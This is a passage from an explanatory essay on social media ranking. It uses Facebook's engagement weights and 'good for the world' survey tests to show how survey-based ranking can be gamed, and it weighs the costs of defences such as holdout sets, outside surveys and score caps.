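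Facebook revised the weights. It cut the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, then decided in 2020 to reduce it to zero. Staff chose between 0 and 0.5 after asking the communications department which was more "externally defendable". In 2021 the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

### "Good for the world" and "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with very large audiences were more likely to be rated bad. Its engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and tested ranking those posts lower.

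*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes two versions of the test. The stronger one made objectionable posts less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The weaker version lowered more posts but moved each one down less. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

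Roose and colleagues don't report how large the effect on visits was, or how either version changed users' ratings of their feeds, so readers can't tell whether Facebook gave up a large improvement to avoid a trivial loss. A Facebook spokesman told them that the company never changes News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

A field experiment by outside researchers suggests that the conflict was real. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, randomly hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer adverts. Their own posts were also less toxic.

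The two Facebook cases went wrong at different points. With MSI, the company measured people's values by counting their behaviour, then optimized the count. In the 2020 test, using predicted survey answers apparently had the effect the engineers wanted, but the company also considered visits when deciding whether to launch, which limited how much the answers could affect the feed.

### Choosing the question that suits the company

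A company can also make a survey misleading, without any dishonesty, before anyone optimizes for the answers. The history of the "good for the world" question suggests that platforms try several wordings and keep one that correlates with something they already measure.

Suppose a team tests 20 questions that have nothing to do with retention, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to predict it by luck. The chance that at least one will is:

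1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The team could then truthfully report that it had found a survey question linked to retention. If the link arose by chance, repeating the analysis with new respondents would usually reveal that.

If some wordings really do predict retention, a team that selects for retention will tend to choose questions about habit or expected use. Meta's question about returning may be one of these. The chosen question could pass every later test and still be a poor measure of what people want on reflection. Outsiders could judge this better if companies published the wordings they rejected and explained why.

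### Are surveys harder to game than clicks?

Campaigners can't arrange to receive a random survey, but they can still have more influence than their numbers suggest by answering more often than other users. Suppose 2% of users belong to a campaign and answer 40% of the surveys they see, while everyone else answers 2%. If the platform surveys 10,000 people about a post, it gets 80 answers from campaigners and 196 from the rest, so campaigners give 29% of the answers. If 80% of the other respondents like the post and every campaigner says no, the favourable share falls to 57%.

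Inverse propensity weighting would bring the campaigners' share back to about 2%, provided the platform's model predicted that they were unusually likely to answer. A campaign that recruited people who had rarely answered before would be harder to correct for, and their answers might get very large weights.

Surveys are probably harder than clicks for organized users to manipulate, but random sampling protects only the answers. Survey-prediction models often use predicted likes, shares and comments as features, so someone who buys fake likes may raise a post's predicted survey score without affecting any survey. Sampling also doesn't stop creators from adding a pointless tip to a sneering post, or the company that writes the survey from choosing a flattering question.

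No published study appears to have tracked whether a survey question stayed valid over years in which a platform ranked posts on the answers. Facebook's "worth your time" question would be a good one to study. Each year, the company could compare people's quick answers with the answers the same people gave after more thought, and check whether the gap had grown. The share of favourable answers wouldn't be enough to show whether the question was still valid, because it could rise if posts improved, if creators learned to make posts that the model scores highly, or if the feed changed what users wanted.

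### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to keep some random survey answers out of training and use them only to test the ranking. This shows whether the model is overrating the posts it selects. It also leaves fewer answers to learn from, and the test can be imprecise. Suppose a platform gets 100,000 answers a day, reserves a tenth of them, and divides its users equally between the old ranking and a new one. After two weeks, it could detect a change of about half a percentage point in the share of favourable answers, but not a much smaller one.

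Reserved answers don't help if the question no longer measures what it was meant to measure. If creators have learned to make videos that people call worthwhile but later regret watching, people in the test group will call them worthwhile too. The platform could check with a different question, such as one about regret, that it never uses for ranking. This takes up more of users' time, and if the answers to the two questions conflict, the platform still has to find out why.

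A question used to check a feed's ranking can also become a target. This happened to the question that Tas and Chiraphadhanakul described when Facebook began using the answers to rank viral posts. Even if engineers never train on a question, they optimize for it to some extent when they launch only the changes that improve its answers.

Surveys run by outsiders are harder for a company to turn into a target. *What on social media is bad for the world?* describes a repeated survey of American adults. In one wave, a third reported seeing content they considered bad for the world. Only Facebook and email showed a significant decrease in these reports from a year earlier. The survey can reveal a trend that a platform would prefer not to publish, but it relies on people's memories and doesn't show which posts they saw.

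Keeping a holdout group for a year or more can reveal slow effects, such as people getting tired of a certain kind of video. But users in the group miss out on any improvements, and engineers have to maintain the old system. A holdout group also can't reveal most of what creators do in response to a ranking change. When Polish parties posted more attacks, people in Facebook's holdout group could see those attacks too. To measure such effects, a platform would have to change the ranking in some regions or countries and not in others, which leaves far fewer units to compare.

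A platform can limit the damage from overrated posts by capping how many points the survey term can add. In Ines's feed, that term adds 0.30 points to the roof post and 0.15 to the referee post. With a cap of 0.25, the roof post still comes first, by 0.357 to 0.344. With a cap of 0.20, the roof post scores 0.307 and the referee post returns to the top. A cap low enough to stop every overrated post will also hold back some of the posts the survey was meant to promote, and will give engagement more influence over the ranking.

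Changing the wording of the survey question every year or two would make it harder for creators to tailor posts to one question. But the platform would need new answers to retrain its model, and it could no longer compare this year's scores directly with last year's. It could ask both versions for a few months to link the two sets of scores, though it would collect fewer answers to each. Each change would also give the platform another chance to pick the question that makes its feed look best.
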